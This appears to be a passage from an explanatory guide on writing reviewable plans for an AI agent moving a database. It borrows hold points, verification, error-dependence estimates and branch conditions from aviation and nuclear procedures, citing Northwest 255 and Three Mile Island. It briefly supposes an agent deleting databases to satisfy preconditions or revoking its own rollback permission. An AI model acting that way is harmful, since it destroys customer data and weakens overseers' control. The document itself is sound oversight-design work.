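Holds on minor steps can also make holds on major steps less effective, because the reviewer may become less careful. Suppose a plan has two major steps like the one above and 18 minor steps that each have a 2% chance of a $1,000 loss. At a 60% catch rate, the holds on the two major steps are worth $1,200 in total, and each minor hold is worth $12. Holds on all 20 steps would be worth $1,416 if the reviewer stayed equally careful.

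But people who have to approve many things may start approving without looking. If the catch rate fell to 40%, all 20 holds together would be worth $944, less than the two alone. Below a catch rate of about 51%, adding the 18 minor holds would do harm even if the reviewer's time were free. At $25 of the reviewer's time each, the minor holds lose money even at the full 60%.

After an incident, changing when a step happens can be better than adding a hold. Barshi and colleagues warn against similar quick fixes in the cockpit. In one of their examples, a crew rejected a take-off because they had not set the flaps. The crew had been interrupted while running the before-takeoff procedure during taxi. Barshi and colleagues would move that procedure to a different time rather than add another checklist item just before the runway. Similarly, if an agent's copies keep going wrong because orders arrive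 during the copying, closing the shop first is better than adding a hold after every table.

### Two hold points in the database plan

The revised plan has two entry conditions: the head of the web shop has agreed to close it from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m. on Sunday, and nobody has scheduled other work on A or B for that night. The backup goes to vol-C1, a disk volume on a third server, C.

| Step | What must be true first |
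|---|---|
| 1. Close the shop to new orders. | The time is between 2:00 and 2:10 a.m. |
| 2. Write a backup of the orders database to vol-C1. | A has received no order for five minutes. vol-C1 is not attached to A or B. |
| 3. Restore the backup to a test database on C. | C has no database with the test database's name. |
| 4. Copy the orders database from A to B. | B has no database with the same name. |
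| 5. Point orders-db at B. | A, B and the test database contain the same number of orders. |
| 6. Place a test order and find it on B. | The test account can't trigger a payment or a delivery. |
| **Hold 1: database administrator** | |
| 7. Reopen the shop. | The administrator has released Hold 1. The order application has no open connection to A. |
| **Hold 2: head of billing** | |
| 8. Stop the database service on A. | The head of billing has released Hold 2. No program has connected to the database on A for seven days. |
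| 9. Power off A. | No other service on A is in use. |

At Hold 1, the database administrator reads the three order counts directly from the databases. B should have exactly one more order than either A or the test database, because of the test order in step 6. The administrator also compares a sample of recent orders, since the counts can be correct even if the contents differ. If the counts are wrong, the sampled orders differ, or nobody has answered within 20 minutes, the agent points orders-db back at A and reopens the shop there, so the company loses a night's work but no orders.

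Hold 2 can last for days, because the shop is open and waiting only requires keeping A running. The head of billing receives a list of every program that has connected to A since the switch. An empty list suggests that nothing still uses A, but seven days of connections might miss a report that finance runs once a month. The head of billing would have to ask finance about such reports or keep A running until the month-end reports have gone out.

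## Verification steps

Most of the conditions in the revised database plan depend on an earlier step having worked. For example, the agent may point the network name orders-db at server B only if A, B and the test database contain the same number of orders. A person or program has to check that they do, and how much a reviewer can trust the result depends on what the checker looked at.

### What a check confirms

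NUREG-0899, the US guidance on emergency operating procedures, distinguishes three checks: that a control has sent a command signal, that the equipment has responded, and that a person has carried out the step correctly. Suppose an operator closes a valve from the control room. A lamp beside the switch may show that the signal went out, while a flow meter shows that the valve has shut. A colleague can confirm that the operator used the right switch.

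A verification step should not rely on the command signal alone. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open after the control system signalled it to close. The lamp on the control panel responded to the signal, so it went out, and the operators thought the valve was shut. The reactor lost cooling water through the open valve for more than two hours.

Software can mislead an agent in the same way. When the agent points orders-db at B, the name service may reply "change accepted", which confirms only that it accepted the command. A lookup from the machine that runs the order application would show whether the change has reached that machine. But if the agent changed orders-db-test by mistake and then looked up orders-db-test, the reply and the lookup would both seem correct. To catch that error, someone has to compare the name in the command with the name in the plan.

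A step can pass all these checks and still not achieve its purpose, so Barshi and colleagues separate verification from validation. A flight crew can verify that an engine has started as soon as the exhaust gas temperature begins to rise, but they can validate that it is running properly only when all the readings are stable and normal. A plan therefore needs to specify when to make each check as well as what to check.

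Barshi and colleagues want a verification step wherever a missed action would cause trouble later in the sequence or the flight. They treat it as a fallback for interruptions that the designer can't prevent by moving the action, changing it or giving it to another crew member. For instance, taxiing on one engine saves fuel during long delays but requires the crew to start another engine while taxiing. Checking that all engine readings are normal before the aircraft enters the runway reduces the danger, but the crew still has to do two jobs at once.

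### Northwest Airlines flight 255

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed just after taking off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, had taken off with its flaps and slats retracted. These extend from the back and front edges of the wing to let an aircraft fly safely at lower speeds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated that, with both set correctly, the aircraft would have passed 600 feet above its first point of impact.

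NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) describes the airline's thorough check of the flaps, which was the first item on the taxi checklist. The first officer had to check the position of the flap handle, then confirm that the flap indicator matched it and that a slat light was on. He would call out the setting, and the captain would read the indicator and reply with the setting he saw. The item thus covered the command, the equipment's response and the first officer's work.

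The crew never started this checklist. The captain was supposed to call for it, and the first officer was supposed to ask about it if the call was late, but the cockpit voice recorder captured neither. The crew was busy during the taxi. Air traffic control had changed the direction of take-offs, so the first officer had to listen to new airport information and look up whether the aircraft was light enough for the shortest available runway. The captain missed a turn, and a controller gave the crew a new route. Someone in the cockpit said that the take-off speeds were okay, and the captain mentioned the trim setting. Both items are on the taxi checklist, but nobody replied to either remark.

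Until eight months before the accident, the crew would have had another chance to catch the error. Republic Airlines, which Northwest bought in 1986, used to have its DC-9-82 crews set the flaps once for taxiing and again for take-off, so the before-takeoff checklist included them. In May 1985 Republic told crews to select the take-off setting when they began to taxi, and added the item to the taxi checklist. Both lists included the item during the transition, until the airline removed it from the before-takeoff list in December 1986, with the regulator's approval. The change reduced the crew's work just before take-off. But the crew of flight 255 properly completed three of the four items still on the before-takeoff list, even though the captain never called for it, so they might well have noticed the flaps if the item had still been there.

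A warning should also have sounded when the crew began the take-off, but the warning system had no power because a circuit breaker was not passing current. The NTSB could not determine why. Investigators later tested 19 breakers from the same circuit in other Northwest DC-9-82s. Three did not conduct when latched closed, although X-rays appeared to show their contacts touching. Someone who looked only at the position of such a breaker would have concluded that the circuit was working.

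The crew had no indication that the warning system wasn't working. The airline's training manager testified that pilots had learned to expect a fail light if the system broke down. NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* recommended modifying these aircraft so that the light would come on. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989), a pilot riding in the cockpit reported hearing the system call "flaps, flaps" as the aircraft taxied in at Saginaw, about two hours before the accident. If he remembered correctly, a test that afternoon would have found nothing wrong.

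### How people misuse checks

The crew of flight 255 had also cut short the checklist they did complete. Before engine start, the first officer read out its last three items together: ignition, seat belt sign and beacon. The captain was supposed to set each switch and reply. Instead, the first officer answered "They're all on" himself and declared the checklist complete before the captain said "On, on, on."

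Degani and Wiener saw pilots on other flights merge items in the same way, and saw some reply without looking at the control. A pilot who hears several items at once has to remember which ones he has checked. If he recites the expected answer without looking, his reply is evidence only that he knows the checklist.

Looking at a control doesn't always reveal that it is in the wrong position. Degani and Wiener describe pilots who look at a wrongly set control and see it in its usual position, because it has been there on every previous flight. After the Detroit accident, two Northwest first officers in other aircraft recalled seeing flight 255 with its flaps extended. One had been about 150 feet from the runway. The flight data recorder showed the flaps were retracted. Expectation may explain the first officers' mistake, although the NTSB did not establish this.

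A backup can also make people less careful. Wiener testified about "primary backup inversion", in which a crew comes to depend on a device meant to catch its lapses. As an aircraft approaches its assigned altitude, a pilot is supposed to call out when it has 1,000 feet to go. An alert sounds with 700 feet to go in case the crew has lost track. Wiener said pilots wait for the alert and then call "a thousand to go".

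#### Keeping one's place

Place-keeping means recording which steps are done, for example by ticking a box for each one. Many nuclear plants have the operator circle a step's number when starting it and draw a line through the circle when finishing. After an interruption, a circle without a line marks a step that was started but may not have been finished.

Barshi and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for the cockpit, where the crew would restart the whole checklist after any interruption. If de-icing delays setting the flaps, they would have the crew repeat the entire before-taxi checklist afterwards. A crew can also recheck the most critical items later.

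Anyone using a set of checklists also has to track which ones are complete. Northwest required the pilot who finished a checklist to announce that it was complete. On flight 255, the recorder captured that announcement only for the checklist before engine start. Ticking off items on the taxi checklist would not have helped, because the crew never started it. It might have helped if the first item on the next checklist had been to confirm that the taxi checklist was complete.

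#### Challenge and response

In the challenge-response method, a reply is most useful when it states the observed setting, as Northwest's flaps item required. A NASA psychologist testified after the Detroit accident that crews who followed the method strictly tended to perform better in a flight simulator. His project was unfinished, and disciplined crews may perform better in general, so this is weak evidence that the method itself prevents errors.

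#### Independent checking

An independent checker determines the state of the equipment without relying on the first person's report. The check usually follows the action, but it has to come first if the action can't be undone. Barshi and colleagues give the example of one pilot entering data in the flight computer and the other verifying the entry before the computer acts on it. Similarly, someone should compare a disk's identifier with the plan before an AI agent deletes the disk.

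### How much a second check adds

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated probabilities for many kinds of human error for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Their method is known as THERP, short for Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Their final edition (1983) has these estimates of how often a person leaves out an item of a written procedure:

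| Length of procedure | With check-off | Without check-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items or fewer | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| More than 10 items | 0.003 | 0.01 |

The estimates for procedures without check-off boxes also apply when people have the boxes but use them incorrectly. If people should use a written procedure but don't, the estimate rises to 0.05 per item.

Small rates add up over a long procedure. If a person carried out a forty-step version of the database plan, and omissions were independent of each other, the chance of leaving out at least one step would be:

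1 − (1 − 0.003)⁴⁰ ≈ 11% with check-off

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴⁰ ≈ 33% without check-off

These values rest largely on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann also drew on records from power plants, simulators, industry and the military, and on experiments with artificial tasks. They considered the results adequate for comparing the merits of procedures and for "gross comparisons among plants". Each omission rate in the table could be three times higher or lower, so the ranges with and without check-off overlap. The estimates support using check-off boxes, but they are too imprecise to predict that exactly 11% of runs will go wrong.

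#### Dependence between checks

Two reviewers who rely on the same order counts can both be misled by them. THERP quantifies this problem using five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, N is the probability that the second check, considered alone, fails. The last two columns assume that N is 0.01 and that the first person's probability of failure is also 0.01.

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails if the first has failed | Value for N = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
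|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.505 | about 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

An independent check reduces the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, but a highly dependent one reduces it only to about 1 in 200.

If dependence is high, a more careful second checker makes almost no difference. If the checker's own failure rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance that both fail only falls from 0.00505 to 0.005005. Changing what the checker looks at, so that dependence becomes low, would cut that chance to about 0.0006, even if the checker's own failure rate stayed at 0.01.

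These formulas also rest on judgement. Swain and Guttmann chose them so that, when N is small, the second failure has a probability of about 5%, 15% or 50% at the three middle levels. The analyst must then decide which level fits a particular pair of checks. This decision can matter more than the error rates, because moving from zero to high dependence multiplies the joint failure rate by about 50. The formulas are most useful for comparing two ways of arranging a check.

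On flight 255, the first officer's and captain's checks of the flaps both depended entirely on someone starting the taxi checklist. The warning system did not depend on the checklist, but it had failed for a separate reason.

### Checks on an agent's own work

An agent can verify a step by reading back its command. This takes little effort and can catch a command that never ran or ended with an error, but it can't catch a misunderstanding. If the agent mistakes B's address for another server's, it will send the wrong address, read it back and find that it matches. For this kind of error, the check is completely dependent on the action.

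A check by a second session of the same model may be somewhat better, because the second session could notice a slip that the first one made, such as two swapped digits. It should work from the plan and fresh readings from the servers, not from the first agent's summary. Even then, both sessions learned the same things in training. If the model wrongly believes that a backup tool includes customers' uploaded files by default, both sessions will probably approve a backup without them. THERP's numbers apply to people, so they can't be used to estimate how dependent two such sessions are, but it would be rash to assume independence.

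An outside source can expose errors that the agent and its copies share. For the orders database, the company that processes the shop's card payments has a list of charges that neither the agent nor server A produced. If it includes a charge for an order that is missing from B, either the copy is incomplete or A never recorded the order. The charges won't match B's orders perfectly, because customers cancel orders and some pay by invoice, so the plan should specify which differences are acceptable before anyone compares the two.

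Readings that look independent can share the same error. Suppose the agent writes one query to count the orders and runs it on A, B and the test database. If the query covers only orders from this year, all three counts could agree even if every older order is missing from B. The database administrator should write a separate query for Hold 1, or at least read the agent's query before trusting the counts.

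Wiener's inversion could also happen here. An agent might check a result only superficially because an administrator will look at it, and the administrator might approve it quickly because the agent has already checked it. The plan can reduce this risk by giving them different things to check, such as having the agent compare totals while the administrator looks at individual orders.

### Adding checks to the database plan

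Barshi and colleagues' rule requires checks only for steps whose failure would cause trouble later. In this plan, steps 2 to 5 need checks because the shop can't reopen safely unless they work, and steps 8 and 9 need them because a failure in either could cause problems for the billing department.

| Step | Verification: was it done? | Validation: did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Write a backup to vol-C1. | The backup tool ended without an error, and the file is on vol-C1. | The trial restore in step 3 succeeds. |
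| 3. Restore the backup to a test database on C. | The restore tool ended without an error, and the test database exists. | The test database has as many orders as A, and 20 recent orders match A in every field. |
| 4. Copy the orders database to B. | The copy job has finished without an error. | B has as many orders as A, and last week's card orders match the payment company's list. |
| 5. Point orders-db at B. | The application's machine finds B's address under that name. | The test order in step 6 appears on B. |
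| 7. Reopen the shop. | The shop's status is "open". | The first ten customer orders appear on B. |
| 8. Stop the database service on A. | The service's status on A is "stopped". | The next invoice run finishes, and its total agrees with the orders on B. |
| 9. Power off A. | The provider's console lists A as off. | The month-end reports finish without errors. |

The trial restore is the most important addition to the original five-line plan, because without it the company would discover a faulty backup only when it needed the file. The administrator chooses the 20 orders to compare in step 3, because the agent might pick orders that it has already confirmed were copied.

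The trial also has to use the backup itself. If the restore command drew some of its data directly from A, the result would look complete even if the file on vol-C1 was useless. Blocking the connection between C and A during step 3 prevents this and tests the restore without A, as the company would have to run it after losing A.

The restore does not have to keep the shop closed much longer. It reads from vol-C1, while the copy in step 4 reads from A, so the agent could run both at the same time if the servers can handle the load. The company could also rehearse the restore on Saturday with an older backup, which would reveal faults in the method, such as a missing password, in time to fix them. The rehearsal would not show that Sunday's file is sound, so the agent would still have to restore that file on the night.

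The checks on steps 8 and 9 take the longest. A's status will change to "off" within minutes, but finance may not run its monthly reports for another three weeks. Until those reports have finished, the company should keep A's disks and be ready to switch A back on.

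## Branch conditions

Each check in the database plan has an acceptable result, but the plan gives instructions for a bad result only at Hold 1. If the trial restore in step 3 fails, the agent could make a new backup, try the restore again or carry on without a backup. A branch condition is a stated test that determines in advance which step follows each result. Reviewers need this information for every result, because a dangerous action may be on a path that the planner doesn't expect the agent to take.

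Barshi and colleagues say that conditional steps often cause confusion, particularly for novices and in rarely used procedures. The same concern applies to a new AI plan, since its readers have no experience with it.

### IF, WHEN, THEN, AND, OR and NOT

In NUREG-0899, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks writers to use these six words as in formal logic, avoid ambiguous mixtures of AND and OR, and cover every condition. *Techniques for Preparing Flowchart-Format Emergency Operating Procedures* (Barnes, Moore and colleagues, 1989) explains that the condition always comes before the action. A step should read "IF the reactor trips, THEN trip the turbine" rather than "Trip the turbine IF the reactor trips", which an operator in a hurry could act on before reaching the condition.

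Barshi and colleagues use IF for something that may or may not happen, and WHEN for something that is very likely to happen and must happen before the action. If a planner confuses the two, an agent could make a serious mistake. For example, a planner might write "IF the copy has finished, THEN compare the order counts." If the copy is still running when the agent reaches this step, the condition is false and the agent may skip the comparison. If the planner had written WHEN, the agent would wait for the copy to finish and then compare the counts.

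But a WHEN step can wait forever, so it needs another condition that ends the wait. In one flowchart example from the Pilgrim plant, operators keep the reactor's water level within a range. They move on to one step when enough boron, which helps stop the nuclear reaction, has gone into the reactor, and to a different step when they can't keep the water above its lower limit. In the database plan, the agent could go to step 5 when the copy has finished, or return the shop to server A if the copy is still running at 2:40 a.m.

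OR means that at least one of the conditions is true, and possibly all of them. If the shop may write orders to A or B but never to both, the plan has to add "but not both". NOT is ambiguous when it applies to a pair. "IF the copy and the backup are NOT complete" could mean that both are incomplete or that at least one is.

#### A bad condition and its repair

Suppose the planner writes this for step 5:

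> Switch the application over if the copy is in step and writes have stopped or the backup is restorable.

"In step" means that B has the same orders as A. "Writes have stopped" means that A is receiving no new orders, and "restorable" means that the trial restore worked. Each of the three conditions can be true or false, so there are eight possible combinations.

The sentence has two readings. If "copy in step and writes stopped" forms one alternative and "backup restorable" the other, the agent may switch in five of the eight combinations, including some in which the copy is incomplete. If the copy must be in step and either of the other conditions will do, the agent may switch in three, and in one of those customers are still placing orders on A. The company wants the agent to switch in only one combination, when all three conditions are true:

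> IF the copy on B matches A,  
> AND writes to A have stopped,  
> AND the backup can be restored,  
> THEN point orders-db at B.

Putting each condition on its own line also makes it harder to miss one. *Developing an Emergency Procedures Writers' Guide*, by Ostrom, Hill and colleagues, describes the rewriting of emergency procedures at a test reactor in Idaho. The reactor's operators asked for IF and THEN to start separate lines, and the whole team accepted the change.

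Some decisions need both AND and OR. Barshi and colleagues would usually split them into separate steps, and Boston Edison requires a decision table, linked questions or another layout that makes the logic clear. In one of Boston Edison's examples, operators wait until any of four listed conditions exists, one of which is that the reactor is shut down and no boron has gone in. Because the "and" is inside a single list item, nobody can attach it to the wrong condition.

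### Eight combinations and three instructions

The repaired step covers one combination of conditions. Suppose the planner also tells the agent to copy again if only the copy is out of sync, and to make a new backup if only the backup is faulty. These two failures are the most likely, and the plan now looks thorough.

| Copy in step? | Writes stopped? | Backup restorable? | Plan with three instructions | Complete plan |
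|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Point orders-db at B | Point orders-db at B |
| No | Yes | Yes | Copy again | Copy again |
| Yes | Yes | No | Make a new backup | Make a new backup |
| No | Yes | No | None | Make a new backup |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | Stop writes |
| No | No | Yes | None | Stop writes |
| Yes | No | No | None | Stop writes |
| No | No | No | None | Stop writes |

Five of the eight combinations have no instruction. The most dangerous of these is probably the one in which the copy is in sync and the backup is good, but writes have not stopped. Everything looks ready, so an agent left to improvise might switch and leave the latest orders behind on A.

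The complete plan doesn't need eight instructions. The agent can ask three questions in order:

1. Have writes to A stopped? If not, stop them and start again at question 1.
2. Is the backup restorable? If not, make a new backup, test it and start again.
3. Is the copy in step? If not, copy again and start again. If so, point orders-db at B.

The question about writes comes first because the answers to the other two go out of date while orders are still arriving. The backup comes before the copy so that the company has a tested one before the agent replaces anything on B.

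Ordering the questions reduces the number of cases more as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but ten ordered questions of this kind lead to only eleven outcomes. A program could also check that no outcome is missing. However, the list treats very different situations alike. If all three conditions are false at 2:40 a.m., the agent may be connected to the wrong server, and "stop writes" is then a poor response.

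A plan can also give conflicting instructions for the same combination of conditions. Suppose one line reads "IF the copy is NOT in step, THEN delete it and copy again", and another reads "IF the backup is NOT restorable, THEN delete nothing." Each is sensible alone, but if the copy is out of step and the backup can't be restored, the agent can't obey both. The reviewer should check that each combination has exactly one instruction, or that the plan states which instruction takes priority.

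#### Unknown results and hidden actions

The answer to a condition can be "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". One of the conditions for starting a Pilgrim emergency procedure is that reactor power "is above 3% or cannot be determined", so operators treat a missing reading as they would a reading above 3%. Similarly, if server C stops responding, the agent can't find out whether the backup is restorable. With three possible answers each, the three conditions have 27 combinations. Treating "unknown" as "no" brings them back to eight.

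Short instructions can conceal actions. "Copy again" looks harmless, but step 4 may start only if B has no database with the same name, and after a failed copy it has one. To copy again, the agent must first delete that database. Barshi and colleagues want an irreversible action flagged in the condition that comes before it. The instruction could therefore read:

> IF the copy is NOT in step AND the shop has never reopened on B (the next action permanently deletes the orders database on B),  
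> THEN delete that database and repeat step 4.

The added condition matters because once the shop has reopened, B has the only copy of the new orders.

The Idaho reactor's procedures use a layout that prompts the writer to think about failure. One column lists the instructions, and a column beside it, headed "Response not obtained", gives the action to take if an instruction doesn't work. An empty cell in that column shows the reviewer where the planner has provided no such action.

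Even this layout may cover only the first failure. Ostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately simple procedure for changing a light bulb. In the last step, the user switches on the lamp and, if it doesn't light, verifies that the switch has power. The procedure ends there, with no instruction for either result.

### Steps that do not run in a fixed order

Most steps in the database plan run once, in numerical order. NUREG-0899 also covers other types of steps, each of which needs its own marking.

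For a recurrent step, Barshi and colleagues want the writer to state what to repeat, when to stop, and whether later steps may go ahead in the meantime. For example, the writer could put, "Every minute, read the free space on B UNTIL the copy has finished. Do not start step 5 in the meantime."

A time-dependent step happens at a given time or after a given interval, and an interval needs a starting point. In "Reopen the shop within 20 minutes", the 20 minutes could start when the shop closes, when the copy finishes or when the request is sent to the administrator.

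Concurrent steps run at the same time. Boston Edison puts a statement at the top listing all the parts to carry out together, then draws the parts side by side. The database plan could read "Carry out steps 3 and 4 concurrently. WHEN both have finished, go to step 5." Concurrent steps are hard to review because their smaller steps can occur in many orders. If the restore and the copy each have three smaller steps, those six steps can occur in 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 different orders. The reviewer can't examine them all, but can check what the two parts share, such as a disk, a network connection or a temporary file with the same name.

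"At any time" can mean two things. The executor may do some steps whenever it likes until a certain point, which Boston Edison marks with the word BEFORE. For example, the agent could send the head of billing the new server's address at any time before Hold 2. Other steps apply whenever a condition arises. Boston Edison calls these override statements and puts them in an IF/THEN table, with shaded lines beside the steps they cover. In its example, operators close off the containment's vents if they expect the release of radioactivity to reach a set limit, whatever step they are on.

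An override in the database plan might read "Steps 2 to 6: IF A receives an order, THEN stop the copy." The condition could arise during any of these five steps, so the reviewer has to work out what the override would do at each one. At step 2 there is no copy to stop, and at step 6 the application is already using B.

### Text, flowcharts and logic tables

Branch conditions written as text can require the reader to remember earlier answers. In one example from Barnes and colleagues, operators start a coolant pump in each loop if pumps are available and the coolant is far enough below boiling. An operator reading this as text has to remember whether pumps are available while checking the temperature margin. In a flowchart, the question about pumps comes first, and an operator with no available pumps never reaches the question about the margin.

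Barnes and colleagues cite several studies in which flowcharts or decision trees worked better than other formats. Nurses diagnosed patients more accurately with decision trees, and people understood telephone dialling instructions better from a flowchart than from prose. Both tasks consist mostly of decisions, and flowcharts are worse for long sequences of actions. They often contain less detail than text, and they split a decision into such small pieces that readers can lose track of how they connect. Barnes and colleagues found so little research on flowchart procedures that they called their own techniques hypotheses.

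The nurses and telephone users each had to find one path, whereas a reviewer has to judge all of them. A logic table like the one above is easier to check for gaps, because anyone can count its rows and see which have no instruction. A flowchart is better for finding loops and tracing where each path ends. It seems best to write the steps of an AI plan as text and add a table for any decision with three or more conditions.

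The table and the text then have to agree. Barnes and colleagues print one feedwater procedure both as text and as nested boxes, but for the same step, the start-up control valves are FWV-33 and FWV-36 in the text and FWV-39 and FWV-40 in the boxes. The text also uses FWV-33 and FWV-36 for another set of valves, so the mistake is probably in the text. A program that generated the table from the plan's text would avoid such differences.

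#### Cross-references

A branch often sends the reader to another procedure, as in "IF the restore fails, THEN follow the company's recovery procedure." Barshi and colleagues advise against this where possible and prefer "Go-in, Stay-in", where a procedure contains every step needed to finish it. If a reference to another procedure is unavoidable, it should give the procedure, step and page, and the other procedure should specify whether the reader should return and to which step.

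The reference also leaves part of what the reviewer is approving out of the plan. The recovery procedure may contain a deletion step, or someone may edit it between the approval on Friday and the move on Sunday. Barshi and colleagues warn that references make versions harder to control, since a change to either document can affect the other. An AI planner can easily copy the relevant steps into the plan. If that makes the plan too long, the planner should at least refer to a fixed version of the other document and list every irreversible step in it.

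### How Three Mile Island changed reactor procedures

Even a complete set of branches covers only the conditions the writer thought to ask about. Reactor procedures used to have this weakness on a much larger scale.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, most emergency procedures were event-oriented. According to the IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions of Nuclear Power Plants* (1985), each one covered a single initiating event from the plant's safety report. Operators had to work out which event explained their readings, then follow the procedure for it. This approach works if the event is on the list, nothing else has failed, and the diagnosis is right.

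At Three Mile Island, the operators thought the relief valve was shut, and they cut back the emergency water supply because a gauge made the cooling system appear too full. According to Ostrom and colleagues, US investigators then found that the procedures gave operators too little help with diagnosis, did not always make it clear which one applied, and dealt with specific events instead of restoring safety functions.

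According to Pacific Northwest Labs' *Guidelines for preparing emergency procedures for nuclear power plants*, the US regulator's action plan after the accident also called for procedures to cover more likely but less severe emergencies, which earlier procedures had neglected.

Function-oriented procedures start from what the plant must keep doing, such as removing heat from the reactor. If a function is failing, operators restore it using the steps in the procedure, without first finding the cause. According to the IAEA, the premise is that operators generally don't need to know what led to a situation to decide how to respond.

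A symptom-oriented procedure links each abnormal reading to an action, while a state-oriented one combines all the readings into an overall plant state. Accidents can happen in endless ways, but only a finite number of states call for different actions. The eight-row table works similarly, since the agent doesn't have to know why the copy is out of sync.

Symptom-based procedures can also cover accidents that nobody has analysed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, those of the boiling-water reactor owners' group apply even to accident sequences with a very small calculated probability. Barshi and colleagues similarly recommend that airlines file an emergency procedure under "Smoke in the cockpit", which the crew can observe, rather than under the system that may have caused the smoke.

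Diagnosis is still useful because an event's own procedure gives the best response if the operators have identified the event correctly, while a function-oriented procedure may only keep things from getting worse. Many plants therefore use both. The Point Lepreau station in Canada has one track for events with a recognised cause and another for safety readings outside their limits, as Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*. In one country that IAEA describes, operators follow the event procedure while a technical adviser watches the overall state of the plant. If certain criteria are met, the adviser orders them to abandon the event procedure. When the two kinds of procedure conflict, IAEA gives priority to the one that restores a critical safety function.

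### Conditions to keep throughout an AI plan

An AI plan could likewise include a few conditions that the agent must maintain at every step. For the database move, they might be:

- Every order that a customer has placed is in at least one database or backup that the agent is not changing.
- Only one database accepts new orders at a time.
- The agent changes nothing except the servers, disk volume and network name listed in the plan.

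The plan also needs a safe state to return to if one of these conditions fails. Until the shop reopens in step 7, the safe state is that the name orders-db points at A, the original database is intact, and the shop is open there. After step 7, the safe state is that the shop runs on B and A stays switched on, and the agent should change nothing more. If B is losing orders, the agent should close the shop and preserve both databases.

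Suppose an order reaches A at 2:20 a.m., while the agent is copying. A customer may have had the payment page open, a telephone salesperson may use a different program, or the shop may never have closed properly. An event-oriented plan needs a branch for each cause. With a function-oriented plan, the agent stops the copy and reopens the shop on A, whatever the cause. As with a failed check at Hold 1, the shop loses only the night's work. If late payments are common, the planner can add a branch for them that tells the agent to wait five minutes and start again from the backup. The agent might then still finish that night, and the general rule still covers every other cause.

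Engineers can work out a reactor's safety functions once and use them for years because the functions follow from the reactor's physics, but a company has to choose the conditions for each job and may forget one. The list above omits privacy, for instance, so it would allow the agent to put the backup where every employee could read customers' addresses. Reviewers should ask what is missing from the list before they study the branches. They should also check that the agent can reach the safe state. If the plan relies on returning to A, the agent shouldn't revoke its own permission to change orders-db halfway through.

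### When to stop and submit a new plan

Sometimes a branch should end the plan. The agent should stop and submit a new one in these cases:

- The remedy includes an irreversible action, or one that affects outsiders, that the reviewer has not approved.
- A result shows that an assumption behind the plan was false, for example because A has a second database that the shop also uses.
- The agent has used up its permitted attempts.
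- No other branch applies, or the agent can't determine which one does.

Predictable, harmless failures don't belong on this list. If a network fault causes one copy in ten to fail, and a second attempt succeeds in 80% of those cases, allowing one retry cuts the share of lost nights from 10% to 2%. Unlimited retries could keep the shop closed until morning.

"Stop" isn't a sufficient instruction either, because the agent may stop at a bad moment. If it does so at 2:40 a.m. without reopening the shop, customers can't order until someone notices. A complete branch would read:

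> IF the copy is NOT in step after the second attempt, THEN:  
> a. Check that orders-db points at A.  
> b. Reopen the shop on A.  
> c. Leave the databases on B and C as they are.  
> d. Send the database administrator the order counts and the copy log.  
> e. Submit a new plan, and change nothing else until the administrator approves it.

The new plan has to start from the servers' current state, so it should begin by listing what the first attempt left behind. B has an incomplete database, C has a test database, and the backup on vol-C1 lacks every order placed since the shop reopened. If the agent resubmitted the old plan unchanged, steps 3 and 4 would fail their preconditions, and the agent might delete both databases to satisfy them.

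A final line such as "IF none of the above applies, THEN return to the safe state and submit a new plan" makes any set of branches formally complete and gives the agent an instruction for situations that nobody foresaw. But a planner could use it to avoid thinking about ordinary failures. A plan that stops whenever anything goes wrong is easy to approve, but the company may lose several nights to abandoned attempts before it moves its database.

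## Whether better-written procedures reduce errors

The rules for steps, holds, checks and branches come mostly from experience and accident investigations. When Ostrom and colleagues searched for guidance before rewriting the Idaho reactor's emergency procedures, they found mostly "good practice" that nobody had proved by experiment. Several studies have since measured the effects of changing an organisation's procedures or introducing a checklist, but most of these organisations changed much more than the wording.

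### An 84% fall in pilot errors

Barshi and colleagues report that, at one airline, procedures developed by their method led to an 84% decrease in the errors that observers saw pilots make. Their summary doesn't define an error or give the number of flights. Decision Research, the institute where one of the group works, describes what is probably the same project in *Human Oriented Procedure Design* and puts the decrease at about 80%, also without giving the number of flights.

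According to Decision Research, errors dropped immediately when pilots at a major US airline began flying with new procedures. A team of the airline's pilots had first described its normal operations in detail and identified points with known problems. Cognitive science researchers helped them work out the likely causes, and new procedures were then written. Pilots trained as observers sat behind crews on their normal routes and logged what they did. Some of the observed pilots then learned the new procedures and used them on passenger flights, again with an observer on board. After the airline adopted the procedures, the researchers measured their effect again at 4 and 8 months. The improvement was similar for routine and safety-critical items.

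The study took place on ordinary flights, and observers were present both before and after the change, so their presence can't easily explain the difference. The later measurements also make it less likely that crews improved only because the procedures were new. But Decision Research doesn't mention a comparison group that received fresh training in the old procedures, so the training itself may account for part of the improvement. The observers would also have known which procedures a crew was using.

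Chance is a less likely explanation because these errors are common. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, counted 899 deviations on 60 flights, or about 15 per flight. At that rate, observers would record hundreds on a few dozen flights.

A more serious problem is that the redesign changed what counted as an error. The airline moved many tasks from the approach and landing to the cruise, when crews are less busy, and eliminated others, so crews could no longer forget them. Suppose a crew completed 50 items per flight and got 4% wrong, making two errors. If the airline removed 20 items and the crew still got 4% of the rest wrong, the count would fall by 40%, to 1.2, even though the crew was no more reliable on any item. For the count to fall by 80%, to 0.4, the error rate on the remaining items would also have to drop to about 1.3%.

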